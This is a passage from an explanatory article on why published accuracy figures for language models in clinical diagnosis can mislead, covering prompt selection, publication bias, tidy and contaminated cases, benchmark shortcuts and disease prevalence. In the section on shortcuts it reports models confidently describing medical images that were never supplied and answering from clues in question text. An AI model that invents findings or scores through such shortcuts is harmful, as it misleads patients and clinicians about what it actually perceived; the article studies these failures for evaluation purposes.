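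Tuning can also bring a real improvement, so the practical question is how much of an apparent gain will last. Suppose the true accuracies of the candidate prompts follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors that the prompts do not share. The share of the winner's apparent advantage over the average prompt that should survive on new cases is

> τ² / (τ² + σ²)

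If the prompts truly differ by about 3 points (τ = 3), accuracy is 75% and ρ = 0.75, σ on 50 cases is also about 3 points, so only about half the apparent gain is real. On 1,000 cases, σ is 0.7 points and 95% of the gain is real. The prompt with the highest score is still the best choice either way, but after testing on only 50 cases, the team should not expect it to score as high again.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of reasoning on systems that rewrite their own prompts and keep the best version. The selection sets had between 8 and 256 items, and a separate set of 600 items was used to measure the true effect. Across nine settings, the share of the gain that remained on the separate set was about what a model of pure noise predicted. This is good evidence that simple statistics can predict the loss without assuming any special flaw in the language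 models.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*: which prompt did best on the items at hand, and how well the whole procedure of tuning a prompt and then using it would do on new items. Most papers report the answer to the first question, although hospitals need the answer to the second.

Their experiments used maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 open-weight models and two automatic prompt-search methods. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions used to select it, it scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. That range probably exaggerates the effect of luck, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights (a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only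 about 11% more weight). Part of the gap is therefore the real advantage of the better prompt.

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly chose the winner on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest. The average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both. The difference is small, but it reflects only the final choice, because the search had produced its shortlist on separate questions. A clinical team that invents, revises and scores its prompts on the same few dozen cases does not have that separation at any step.

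It is hard to establish how often clinical teams do this. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies published by October 2023 and found that 136 (99.3%) did not describe a prompt testing phase. But their detailed table lists three studies that did, so the correct figure may be closer to 98%. In nearly all of these studies, readers could not tell how the researchers had arrived at the prompt.

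Some teams gave no description because they used the first question that came to mind, which involves no selection and may well understate what the model can do. Others tried several wordings and did not mention it. Readers cannot tell from the review which teams did which. Huo and colleagues found that 68% of the studies published their full prompts, but a published prompt does not show how many others the team discarded. Only about a third of the studies gave the number of queries, and 98% had no power calculation, the usual way to fix the number of cases in advance. A team without a fixed number can also stop when the score looks good, which is another form of selection.

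### Which studies reach the reader

Selection between studies works in the same way. Suppose many teams each test a model whose true accuracy is 75% on 30 random patients, and a paper appears only if the score is 80% or higher. A team needs at least 24 right answers to publish, which happens 35% of the time. The average score in the published papers is about 83%, even if every team reports its results honestly.

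With 300 patients per study, only about one team in 40 would reach 80%, and the published average would be about 81%. Large studies also tend to be published whatever their results, because they take more time and money and more people know about them. If journals and authors publish small studies only when they reach 80%, but publish all the large ones, the published small studies will average 83% and the large ones 75%, for the same model and the same kind of patient. A tendency for smaller studies to report better results is called a small-study effect.

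Researchers usually look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, with its result on one axis and its size or precision on the other. If results differ only by chance, the large studies cluster together and the small ones scatter evenly to both sides, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, the wide end of the funnel is thin on one side. Egger's regression test checks whether results drift in one direction as precision falls.

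*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known analysis of this kind for language models. It combined 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI, published up to June 2024, and found a pooled accuracy of 52.1% (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%). Physicians in general were 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the models, but the interval ran from physicians being 2.3 points less accurate to 22.0 points more accurate. Expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate than the models (4.4 to 27.1). Physicians still in training were about as accurate as the models, with a very wide interval.

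These figures come from old models, including GPT-4 in 54 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 40, so the 52.1% is a poor guide to what a current model would score. The study designs are less dated. Test sets ranged from 6 to 751 cases, with a median of 60. Fifty-seven of the 83 studies had fewer than 100 cases, and 27 had 30 or fewer. Takita and colleagues judged 63 studies (76%) to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the test set was small or because nobody outside the company that built the model knew what was in its training data.

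Egger's test gave a P value of .045, which the review describes as suggesting a risk of publication bias. That is only just below the usual threshold of .05, and a P value does not show which side of the funnel plot has too few studies. According to the review's methods, the test also concerned the comparison between models and physicians, which only 17 of the studies made, rather than the accuracy of the models. Authors may have been more willing to publish results when a model kept up with doctors, but this one test is weak evidence of that.

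Researchers do publish disappointing results from small test sets, perhaps because a failure was as newsworthy as a success in the first years of ChatGPT. If they published only scores of 80% and above, the pooled accuracy could not be as low as 52.1%. Two of the small studies discussed earlier are among the 83 pooled studies, and in one of them GPT-4 was right for only 10 of 30 emergency patients.

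Reviews can also select among results. When a study had tried several prompts with one model, Takita and colleagues averaged the scores, which removes the advantage of the luckiest prompt if every score was reported. In *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies with 4,762 cases, and recorded only the best model when a study had tested several. One study had tested ten models on 124 cases. If all ten had been equally good, with a true accuracy of 75%, the best would have scored up to 6 points too high by chance. The review's range of 25% to 97.8% for the accuracy of the main diagnosis therefore leaves out the weaker models in these studies, and a hospital that picks a model for reasons other than its test score should expect lower accuracy.

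### Do small studies actually report higher accuracy?

If selection were strong, small studies of language models should report clearly higher accuracy than large ones. Takita and colleagues found no significant difference between studies at high and low risk of bias (P = .92). This is close to a comparison of small and large studies, because 57 of the 63 high-risk studies used fewer than 100 cases and all 20 low-risk studies used at least 100. Preprints also did not differ significantly from peer-reviewed papers (P = .28).

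This is the most direct evidence available on language models, and it counts against the idea that small tests generally inflate scores. However, the review gives no interval for the gap, so a moderate difference remains possible. The small and large studies also differed in specialty, models and case difficulty, which could have hidden real inflation in the small studies.

There are many more studies of ordinary diagnostic tests, such as scans and blood tests. They usually measure accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the same odds in people without it. A useless test has a ratio of 1. The invented lung-clot test, with 18 clots found and 2 missed, and 5 false alarms and 15 correct negatives, has a ratio of (18/2) / (5/15), or 27.

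van Enst, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2015), in *Small-study effects and time trends in diagnostic test accuracy meta-analyses*, took 46 meta-analyses with 859 studies between them. Within each meta-analysis, they checked whether accuracy changed with the number of participants, and then they combined the 46 answers. They had expected small studies to look better. If anything, small studies looked slightly worse. The odds ratio rose by a factor of 1.01 for every 100 extra participants (P = .07), and it was 1.26 times as high in the largest third of studies as in the smallest third, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.64. The effect was clearest in studies of imaging, where the odds of detecting the disease rose by a factor of 1.13 for every 100 extra patients who had it (P = .002).

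van Enst and colleagues do not think that journals prefer small studies with poor results. They mention an older suggestion that researchers stop a study early when the test performs badly and publish it anyway, which would make the disappointing studies small. Another possibility is that large studies often rely on routine hospital data. If doctors there confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients whose test was positive, the missed cases stay hidden and the test looks better than it is. This second explanation is a useful warning for language models too, because it means that a large cohort can also give a score that is too high.

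Lu, Phua and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Small Study Effects in Diagnostic Imaging Accuracy*. Across 668 imaging studies from 31 meta-analyses, less precise studies reported higher accuracy. The slope was steep (2.19, with an interval from 1.49 to 2.90) and similar for all types of scan. Of the 26 meta-analyses that had formally tested for publication bias, 21 had found none. Lu and colleagues conclude that such tests often miss the bias because a single meta-analysis has too few studies.

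The two teams measured size differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Van Enst and colleagues used the number of participants. Lu and colleagues used the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio, which they prefer because it reflects everything that affects a study's precision. But this standard error also depends on accuracy. For example, suppose two studies each test 50 sick and 50 healthy people. If the test is right for 40 people in each group, the odds ratio is 16 and the standard error is 0.50. If it is right for 48 in each group, the odds ratio is 576 and the standard error is 1.02, so the more accurate study counts as less precise. Some of the slope would therefore appear even if every study were the same size and nobody had withheld any results.

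Neither paper settles the question for diagnostic tests in general. The strongest evidence that small studies overstate performance comes from models that researchers trained themselves. In *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019) reviewed published attempts to recognise psychosis from brain scans. Accuracy fell as sample size rose, with a correlation of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for a first episode of psychosis, after they excluded one outlier study. The funnel plot was lopsided towards high accuracy (P = .013), and because it used sample size, it avoids the problem of the two equal-sized studies.

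They suggest two causes. One is publication bias, and the other is that small samples tend to be more uniform, because strict entry rules select similar patients whose shared pattern is easier for an algorithm to learn. In their own data from 956 people in five samples, however, the smallest sample gave the lowest accuracies, though the five may have been too similar in size for a fair test.

The same paper gives an unusually open example of selection within a study. Vieira and colleagues tested four algorithms on three kinds of brain measurement in five samples, which gave 60 accuracies between 41% and 70.5%. The two best results, both about 70%, would have looked respectable if published alone. When they tried those two models on the other samples, accuracy fell to between 49% and 61%. Differences between scanners and patients probably explain part of the fall, but Vieira and colleagues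 rightly point out that reporting only the best results would have been misleading.

Only part of this carries over to zero-shot tests. A general-purpose model does not learn from the hospital's sample, so a uniform group of patients cannot distort its training, though it can still make the test easier. Publication bias could affect both kinds of research equally. However, *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, a meta-analysis of systems that read radiology reports, found no sign of a lopsided funnel in a similar test (P = .67). This is indirect evidence against publication bias in zero-shot tests, because the meta-analysis covers several types of language-processing system, but it leaves no reason to assume that every part of the field has the same bias.

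### What a lopsided funnel plot can show

Using a funnel plot to detect publication bias assumes that all the studies measure the same thing. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on textbook vignettes and 70% accurate on hospital records. Vignettes take effort to write, so the vignette studies have about 30 cases each, while the hospital studies have about 3,000. Even if every team publishes its result, the funnel plot will be badly lopsided, with high scores among the small studies. An analyst who mistook this pattern for publication bias would wrongly adjust the pooled score.

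A funnel plot can also look symmetrical when low scores have gone unpublished. If the small studies use the most puzzling cases from medical journals and the large ones use ordinary examination questions, the small studies will report lower accuracy. Publication bias could then raise the small studies' scores just enough to make the funnel look symmetrical.

Diagnostic accuracy can depend heavily on which cases are used for testing. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases, and found that models ranked the correct disease first 43.3% of the time. The figure was 52.0% on one collection of cases, RareBench, and 21.7% on another, the Phenopacket Store. This 30-point gap was larger than any difference they found between types of system. The Phenopacket Store has a much higher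 share of extremely rare diseases (53% against 29%), which probably explains part of the gap. However, the comparison was not planned in advance and includes only two results from the Phenopacket Store.

The Phenopacket Store is also large, with more than 9,500 case files, whereas one of the main parts of RareBench has 624 cases. A plot of accuracy against size would very likely slope downwards for that reason alone. One system in the review, DeepRare, ranked the correct disease first in 73% of the cases in that part of RareBench and in 29% of the rare-disease cases from a hospital database. Publication bias cannot explain this difference, because both results appeared in the same paper.

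To separate the effect of selection from the effect of the cases, an analyst has to hold the cases constant. One way is to draw many small random samples from a large test set and compare a model's scores on them with the published scores of small studies that used the same model on the same kind of case. If the published scores are higher than the scores on nearly all the random samples, selection has probably raised them. For most clinical tasks, researchers have not yet published the large test sets, with results for each case, that this comparison requires.

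## Tidy cases, familiar cases and shortcuts

The man with the new knee has nearly every textbook sign of a lung clot, and nothing in his description points to another illness. A model that identifies his clot may still do badly on a ward. It may have answered correctly because his case is easy, because its training data included a very similar one, or because the question contains clues that no real patient would provide.

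### Tidy cases

A case appears in a journal or textbook only after the patient has a firm diagnosis and both a doctor and an editor consider the case worth publishing. By then the writer knows which facts turned out to matter, but staff treating a patient on a ward don't know that yet.

This selection changes the mix of patients, and the accuracy of a diagnostic test depends on that mix. Researchers call this a spectrum effect. Suppose the lung-clot model finds 95% of clots with textbook signs and 60% of the less typical ones. If 17 of the 20 clots in the vignettes are textbook cases, it should find about 18 of the 20, or 90%. If only half the clots in the hospital are textbook cases, the same model's sensitivity there will be 77.5%.

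Published cases can also be much harder than ordinary ones. *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes clinicopathologic conferences, in which a specialist reasons through a difficult case before learning what the pathologist found. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, tested GPT-4 on 70 of these conferences from 2021 and 2022. Their prompt described how such a conference works and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. They developed it on seven conferences from 2023, so they did not tune it on the test cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 27 cases (39%, Wilson interval 28% to 50%). Its list, which averaged nine entries, included the right diagnosis in 45 cases (64%).

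The difficulty of the cases lowers these scores, but their tidiness raises them. GPT-4 also had a hint, because the prompt identified the case as coming from a conference. In conference cases, a rare disease is often a better guess than a common one, but guessing this way in an emergency department would lead to many unnecessary tests. Kanjee and colleagues call the conferences "diagnostic puzzles" and ask for studies with real patients. They also think their figures are probably too low, because the model did not receive some important information.

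The result is repeatable. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, another team tested GPT-4 on 75 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and found the right diagnosis on its list in 68% of them. The team combined the lists from four runs, which gave about 15 diagnoses per case, so we should expect a slightly higher figure. The agreement is reassuring for this kind of case but provides very little evidence about any other kind.

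Newer systems do far better on these puzzles. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) reports that the system solved up to 85.5% of 304 cases adapted from the same journal, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes an "orchestrator" that works through a case step by step, so the system is more than a single model with a single prompt. The doctors' 20% is more useful for judging the cases. Experienced physicians surely diagnose far more than a fifth of their own patients correctly, so a score on these cases, high or low, doesn't show how often a doctor or system would be right in ordinary practice.

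A low score can be a good result. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* covers 90 patients who had typically waited more than seven years for a diagnosis. Two models found the diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of these patients, compared with 5.6% for clinical review.

### The same illness with less of the story

Measuring the effect of tidiness requires presenting the same patients in different ways. Reese, Danis and colleagues did this in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, using 75 conferences from the same two years and Kanjee and colleagues' instructions. They describe the conference reports as almost literary and estimate that writing one from a typical patient's notes and results would take many hours, if not days. For a sparser version, they used a program to extract the signs and symptoms as terms from a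 standard vocabulary and put them in bare sentences, for example, that the patient had an enlarged spleen and gallstones three months before admission.

| What GPT-4 received | Test | Right diagnosis on its list |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the specialist's discussion | Kanjee and colleagues | 45 of 70 (64%) |
| The first doctor's account | Reese and colleagues, July 2023 | 29 of 75 (39%) |
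| Extracted signs and symptoms | the same, July 2023 | 8 of 75 (11%) |
| The first doctor's account | the same, August 2023 | 16 of 75 (21%) |
| Extracted signs and symptoms, in order of time | the same, August 2023 | 8 of 75 (11%) |
| The same, with history and treatments added by hand | the same, August 2023 | 10 of 75 (13%) |

The drop from 64% to 39% probably came from where Reese and colleagues ended the narrative. They seem to have stopped it earlier, after the first doctor had spoken, which can leave out the scans that a radiologist describes next. The July and August results differ because OpenAI changed the model in between.

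The drop from 39% to 11% may not be due to style alone, because the bare sentences also left out facts, including past illnesses, family history and current treatment. When the team restored those facts by hand in August, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in 10 cases, compared with 16 from the narrative. The study shows that GPT-4 did much worse with sparse information, but a difference of six cases is weak evidence of how much the polished narrative helps by itself. Hospital records usually contain more than a list of symptoms, and they are incomplete in other ways.

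*Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy* compares different patients with the same disease. For each of 63 diseases, it pairs a standard exam vignette with a published case report. GPT-4 was right on 54 of the vignettes (85.7%) and 47 of the case reports (74.6%). It could give up to three diagnoses for each case report, and any correct one counted. Its first diagnosis was right in only 33 of the case reports.

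The paper's P value of .002 cannot come from a McNemar test of whether one format was harder. With a net difference of seven cases, the lowest exact P value that test can give is .016, and only if all seven disagreements went the same way. The .002 appears to mean only that GPT-4 tended to succeed on the same diseases in both formats. Case reports were probably harder than exam vignettes, as expected, but the size of the difference cannot be determined from this sample.

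### Early and late in the same case

A tidy case is easiest at the end, when all the results are in. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Mass General Brigham hospital group in Boston, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages. They first gave a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early findings, and later chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported that all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

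The 80% failure rate depends heavily on the scoring. The manual's questions are select-all-that-apply. Medical students matched each free-text answer to the options, and an answer earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The failure rate is the share of questions without full credit, so a list with four of the five correct conditions counted as a failure, the same as a list with none. The paper reports that failure rates for differentials were "often" above 80%, which is a slightly weaker claim than the one in the press account.

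Suppose a question has ten options, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of the time, and so fail the question 80% of the time. A final diagnosis normally has one right answer, so this effect lowers its score much less. Rao and colleagues also report an accuracy measure that seems to give partial credit. On that measure, the gap between final-diagnosis and differential questions is much smaller, with final-diagnosis questions about 21 percentage points higher in their statistical model. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90% for every model.

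Differentials were the weakest part on either measure, so the finding holds, but it is milder than the headline. No doctors answered the same questions under the same rule, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. They still write that clinicians refine a differential while models settle too early on one answer, a contrast their data cannot show. They also left off the optional reasoning settings that let a model work through a problem before it answers, so the scores may understate what a user would get with them on.

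For ordinary patients, the high final-diagnosis score is more suspect than the low differential score. By the time a model names the final diagnosis, the vignette has supplied the results of well-chosen tests. On a ward, somebody has to choose those tests, and the early differential guides that choice. So a hospital that wants help with newly arrived patients should look at scores from the first stage of a case, preferably with partial credit and with doctors answering the same questions.

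### Familiar cases

The MSD vignettes are public, and Rao and colleagues could not rule out that some models had seen them during training. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test cases or their answers, though not necessarily word for word. If a report describes an unusual combination of findings and then names the disease, a model trained on it may later connect the two without the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

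Suppose a model would be right on 70% of unfamiliar cases, and it remembers the answers to 30% of the cases in a test. Its expected score is

> 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 70% = 79%

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they have to test for contamination indirectly. They can use cases that appeared after the model's training ended, unpublished cases, or familiar cases in new words.

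**Later cases.** A model cannot have memorized a report written after its training data were collected. Kanjee and colleagues chose recent conferences partly for this reason, as most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. However, companies may add later text, which weakens the method. Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff also requires enough cases from both periods. The study of 63 diseases found no difference in accuracy between older and newer case reports, but only nine of the reports were newer. With nine reports, seven correct answers would give a Wilson interval of 45% to 94%.

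Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *LiveClin*, a much larger test based on this principle. They collected case reports from the first half of 2025 and used OpenAI's o3 model to turn each one into a chain of three to six questions, with ten options each, running from the patient's arrival to long-term care. A team of 239 physicians helped remove faulty questions. The test has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions, and the researchers plan to replace the whole set twice a year.

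Wang and colleagues tested 26 models zero-shot. The best model got 35.7% of the cases right, where a case counts as right only if the model answers every question in it correctly. Cases average 4.7 questions, so this score corresponds to about 80% accuracy per question if mistakes are independent. On a random sample of 100 cases, chief physicians beat every model, while GPT-5 and o3 did slightly better than attending physicians.

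The evidence on familiarity comes from a pilot comparison of cases from different periods. GPT-5 got as many as 45.0% of older cases right, but nearly 10 points fewer among cases that appeared after its training data ended. By the same arithmetic, per-question accuracy fell from about 84% to about 80%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge. Their comparison cannot separate the two, because a model that had never seen the old cases would still do worse on new ones if treatments had changed.

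The new cases may also be harder. Two later sets give an idea of how much difficulty varies from month to month. All nine models in that follow-up scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher on the cases from July 2025 than on the main set, then 2.5 to 2.8 points lower on those from August. The shifts were almost the same for every model, so differences between the cases probably caused them. They are well short of 10 points, so GPT-5's fall probably has something to do with what the model had learned, though how much of it is due to contamination is unknown.

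LiveClin addresses the problem of familiar cases but not that of tidy ones, because its cases are still published reports. The team also required most of the questions in each case to be complex, and o3 helped write the questions that it later answered. Like the 39% from Kanjee and colleagues, the 35.7% is therefore not an estimate of performance on ordinary patients.

**Unpublished cases.** Testing on records that have never left a hospital is the safest protection against contamination. But comparisons with published cases are hard to interpret, because the two sets differ in more than how familiar they are to the model. Unpublished cases may involve more common diseases, which makes them easier, or have less detailed descriptions, which makes them harder. A model could score higher on the unpublished set even if contamination had raised its score on the published one.

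Doctors' scores on both sets can help measure the difference in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 80% on published cases and 68% on unpublished ones, while doctors score 75% and 70%. The unpublished cases are about 5 points harder for the doctors, which leaves only about 7 points of the model's 12-point drop to explain. This estimate is approximate because doctors read journals and may recognise a published case, and what is hard for a doctor may be easy for a model.

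**Reworded cases.** A team can also change a case's wording and incidental details while keeping its medical content. For example, a 58-year-old man with a new knee becomes a 61-year-old woman with a new hip, and the answer should stay the same. If the score falls sharply, the model may have relied on the original wording. However, a model can also remember the original case well enough to recognise it in new words, and then the test won't reveal that it is relying on memory.

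A stronger version of the test changes facts that affect the diagnosis. The team could replace the operation and the swollen calf with a fever and a cough that produces green sputum. If the model still answers "clot", it is either repeating a memorized answer to the original case or failing to account for the changes.

In a *Nature Health* study, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test with software agents that altered test cases to find versions a model would get wrong. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of open-ended health questions, leading models failed more than 70% of the time. Pan and colleagues suggest that high scores on fixed benchmarks may reflect "superficial memorization". That is possible, but a model that had never seen HealthBench might also fail when a program searches for its weak points. Wording that invited a cognitive bias changed the models' recommendations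 in 81% of fairness tests, which is a serious fault but not evidence of memorization. The failure rates come from deliberately difficult wording, so they don't measure how often ordinary rephrasing causes errors.

None of these studies measures how much contamination raises clinical scores in general, but some evidence suggests that its effect has limits. The answer keys to the MSD vignettes cover both the differentials and the final diagnoses, yet the models did much worse on the differentials. If they had simply memorised the keys, they should have done well on both.

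### Shortcuts

A model can also find the right answer from a clue in the test that has nothing to do with the patient's illness. Researchers call this a shortcut, and it doesn't require the model to remember the case. For example, if every question about a set of X-rays asks whether an abnormality is present, and it always is, a model can get every question right by answering "yes". Image questions are useful for studying shortcuts because researchers can ask the same question without the image as a control.

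In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. They tested four leading models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro). On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

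Those percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they include lucky guesses. A fair control has to subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with the image and 50% without it, it has kept 71% of its accuracy, although its answers without the image are no better than a coin toss. With five options per question, guessing gets 20% right, so a model that falls from 60% to 45% without the image has kept 75% of its accuracy but only 62.5% of its advantage over guessing.

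A second experiment avoids this weakness. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On separate test questions, it beat every leading model and scored more than 10 percentage points above the radiologists' average. The base model was a year older than the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. The wording and structure of the questions must therefore contain enough clues to produce a high score, which makes a high score on ReXVQA poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray. Zero-shot models may not use the same clues, however, since they had no such training.

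In a separate set of questions about absent images, the models also confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluations often include, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times each about five kinds of absent medical image, its answers named diseases far more often than normal findings. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers, so a patient whose photograph fails to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

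Other teams have found that the size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 questions from Italian medical exams and replaced each image with a blank one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, while three other models lost 2.4 to 8.5. Those three may have worked out the answers from the text, which is a legitimate skill, or remembered the questions, but the results do not show which. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) shows that careful design can remove most of the clues in the question text. Without images, models got 11.5% to 33% of the open-ended questions right on two older radiology sets, but 2% to 10% on the paper's new set, which is close to guessing.

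Removing the image tests a model in an unusual situation. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) also swapped the image for another patient's. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight open-weight systems, including two text-only models and a simple classifier that used only the image. If the original X-ray showed fluid around the lung, for example, the answer should change from yes to no when the replacement showed none, and stay yes when the replacement showed it too.

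The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Another system changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when the finding changed. The other three multimodal models used the image, but changed only about half of their correct answers when they should have changed all of them.

That last result is less serious than it seems. A system can fail to change its answer because it relied on the question's wording or because it misread the second X-ray, and exchanging the X-rays does not by itself show which happened. Even the image-only classifier, which had no question text, changed only 59.5% of its correct answers.

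The same study shows how the make-up of a test can hide all this. One text-only model scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the systems that received images. It scored 91.8% on the part of the test where every finding was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%. On 200 cases with equal numbers of yes and no answers, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

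Most clinical studies do not include such a control. In the Mass General Brigham study, seven of the 18 models that could take images did significantly better on questions with an image than on questions without one, and the other 11 showed no clear difference. (Fierce Healthcare wrote that "most" models improved with laboratory results and imaging.) The two sets of questions were different, so the ones with images may have been easier. Only testing the models on the same questions with the images removed would show whether the images helped.

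Newer models have since replaced the four that Asadi and colleagues tested, and Lotfinia and colleagues tested only open-weight systems. A current model may well read X-rays better than any of these, but a higher score on the same questions would not show that, because the model may also be better at using the clues in the text. Researchers therefore need to repeat the control for each new model. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could describe absent images even more often than older versions did.

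## Balanced test sets and real disease rates

Half of the 40 lung-clot vignettes describe a patient with a clot, but perhaps one in ten real patients scanned for a lung clot has one. This difference can change a model's score even if every vignette is realistic and new to the model.

A balanced test set, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity when a condition is rare. If a condition affects 2% of patients, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 who have it, and the standard error of a 90% sensitivity is 6.7 percentage points. With 500 positive cases, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Balance also makes it easy to spot a model that gives the same answer for everyone. A model that answers "no" for every patient is 98% accurate on the random sample but only 50% accurate on the balanced one.

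### The same model at two disease rates

Let π be the prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition is present, and let Se and Sp be the model's sensitivity and specificity. Then

> accuracy = Se × π + Sp × (1 − π)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct:

> PPV = Se × π / ( Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) )

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%, and 1,000 patients take the test.

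| | 500 have the condition | 200 have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | 475 | 190 |
| False alarm | 300 | 480 |
| Correct no | 200 | 320 |
| Missed case | 25 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 51% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 28% |

The model is the same in both columns. Its accuracy falls because more of the patients are now free of the disease, and it does worse on that group. If its specificity were higher than its sensitivity, accuracy would rise instead. In either case, the predictive value of a yes falls and that of a no rises (here from 89% to 97%).

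A yes multiplies the odds of the condition by Se / (1 − Sp), here 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence. At 50% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.6:1, a probability of 61%. At 20% prevalence, they rise from 1:4 to only 0.4:1, a probability of 28%.

On the lung-clot vignettes, 18 of the model's 23 positive answers were right (78%). If one patient in ten had a clot, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only 29% of positive answers would be right and accuracy would be 76.5%. Accuracy could not fall below the specificity of 75%, however rare clots became. Prevalence can therefore explain part of the fall in accuracy from 82.5% to 71%, but not all of it unless the true specificity is lower than the vignettes suggested. It may well be, since the interval around it ran from 53% to 89%. Across that range, between 18% and 48% of positive answers would be right at 10% prevalence.

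### Emergency visits in San Francisco

Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested the same models on balanced and natural samples in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*. They started from 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo received the history and physical examination from the doctor's first note. They then answered three yes-or-no questions, zero-shot, about whether the patient should be admitted, whether the patient should have a scan or X-ray, and whether the patient should receive antibiotics. The reference standard was what happened at the visit.

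For each question, the team drew 10,000 visits, half of them positive, to measure sensitivity and specificity. They then drew 1,000 visits, with positives at the hospital's real rate, to measure accuracy. One resident physician with two years of postgraduate training answered the same questions for 200 visits from the balanced sample and all 1,000 from the second.

The paper compares four prompts. Prompt A limited the model to a bare answer. Prompt B added an instruction to recommend the step only "if absolutely required". Prompt C kept that instruction but let the model explain its answer, and prompt D added an instruction to think step by step. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's accuracy with each prompt. The balanced figures and the last column are calculated from the paper's counts.

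| Question | Yes at real rates | GPT-4-turbo, balanced | GPT-4-turbo, real rates | Resident, real rates | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 23.8% | 62% to 70% | 43% to 58% | 83% | 76% (always no) |
| Scan or X-ray | 63.0% | 68% to 71% | 74% | 79% | 63% (always yes) |
| Antibiotics | 17.2% | 71% to 75% | 82% to 83% | 78% | 83% (always no) |

For admission, GPT-4-turbo had a sensitivity of at least 98% with every prompt, but its specificity at real admission rates was only 25% to 45%. Given the sensitivity and specificity from the balanced sample and a prevalence of 23.8%, the expected accuracy is 42% to 55%. The observed accuracy was 43% to 58%. The change in prevalence therefore accounts for the whole drop, without assuming that the second set of notes was harder to classify.

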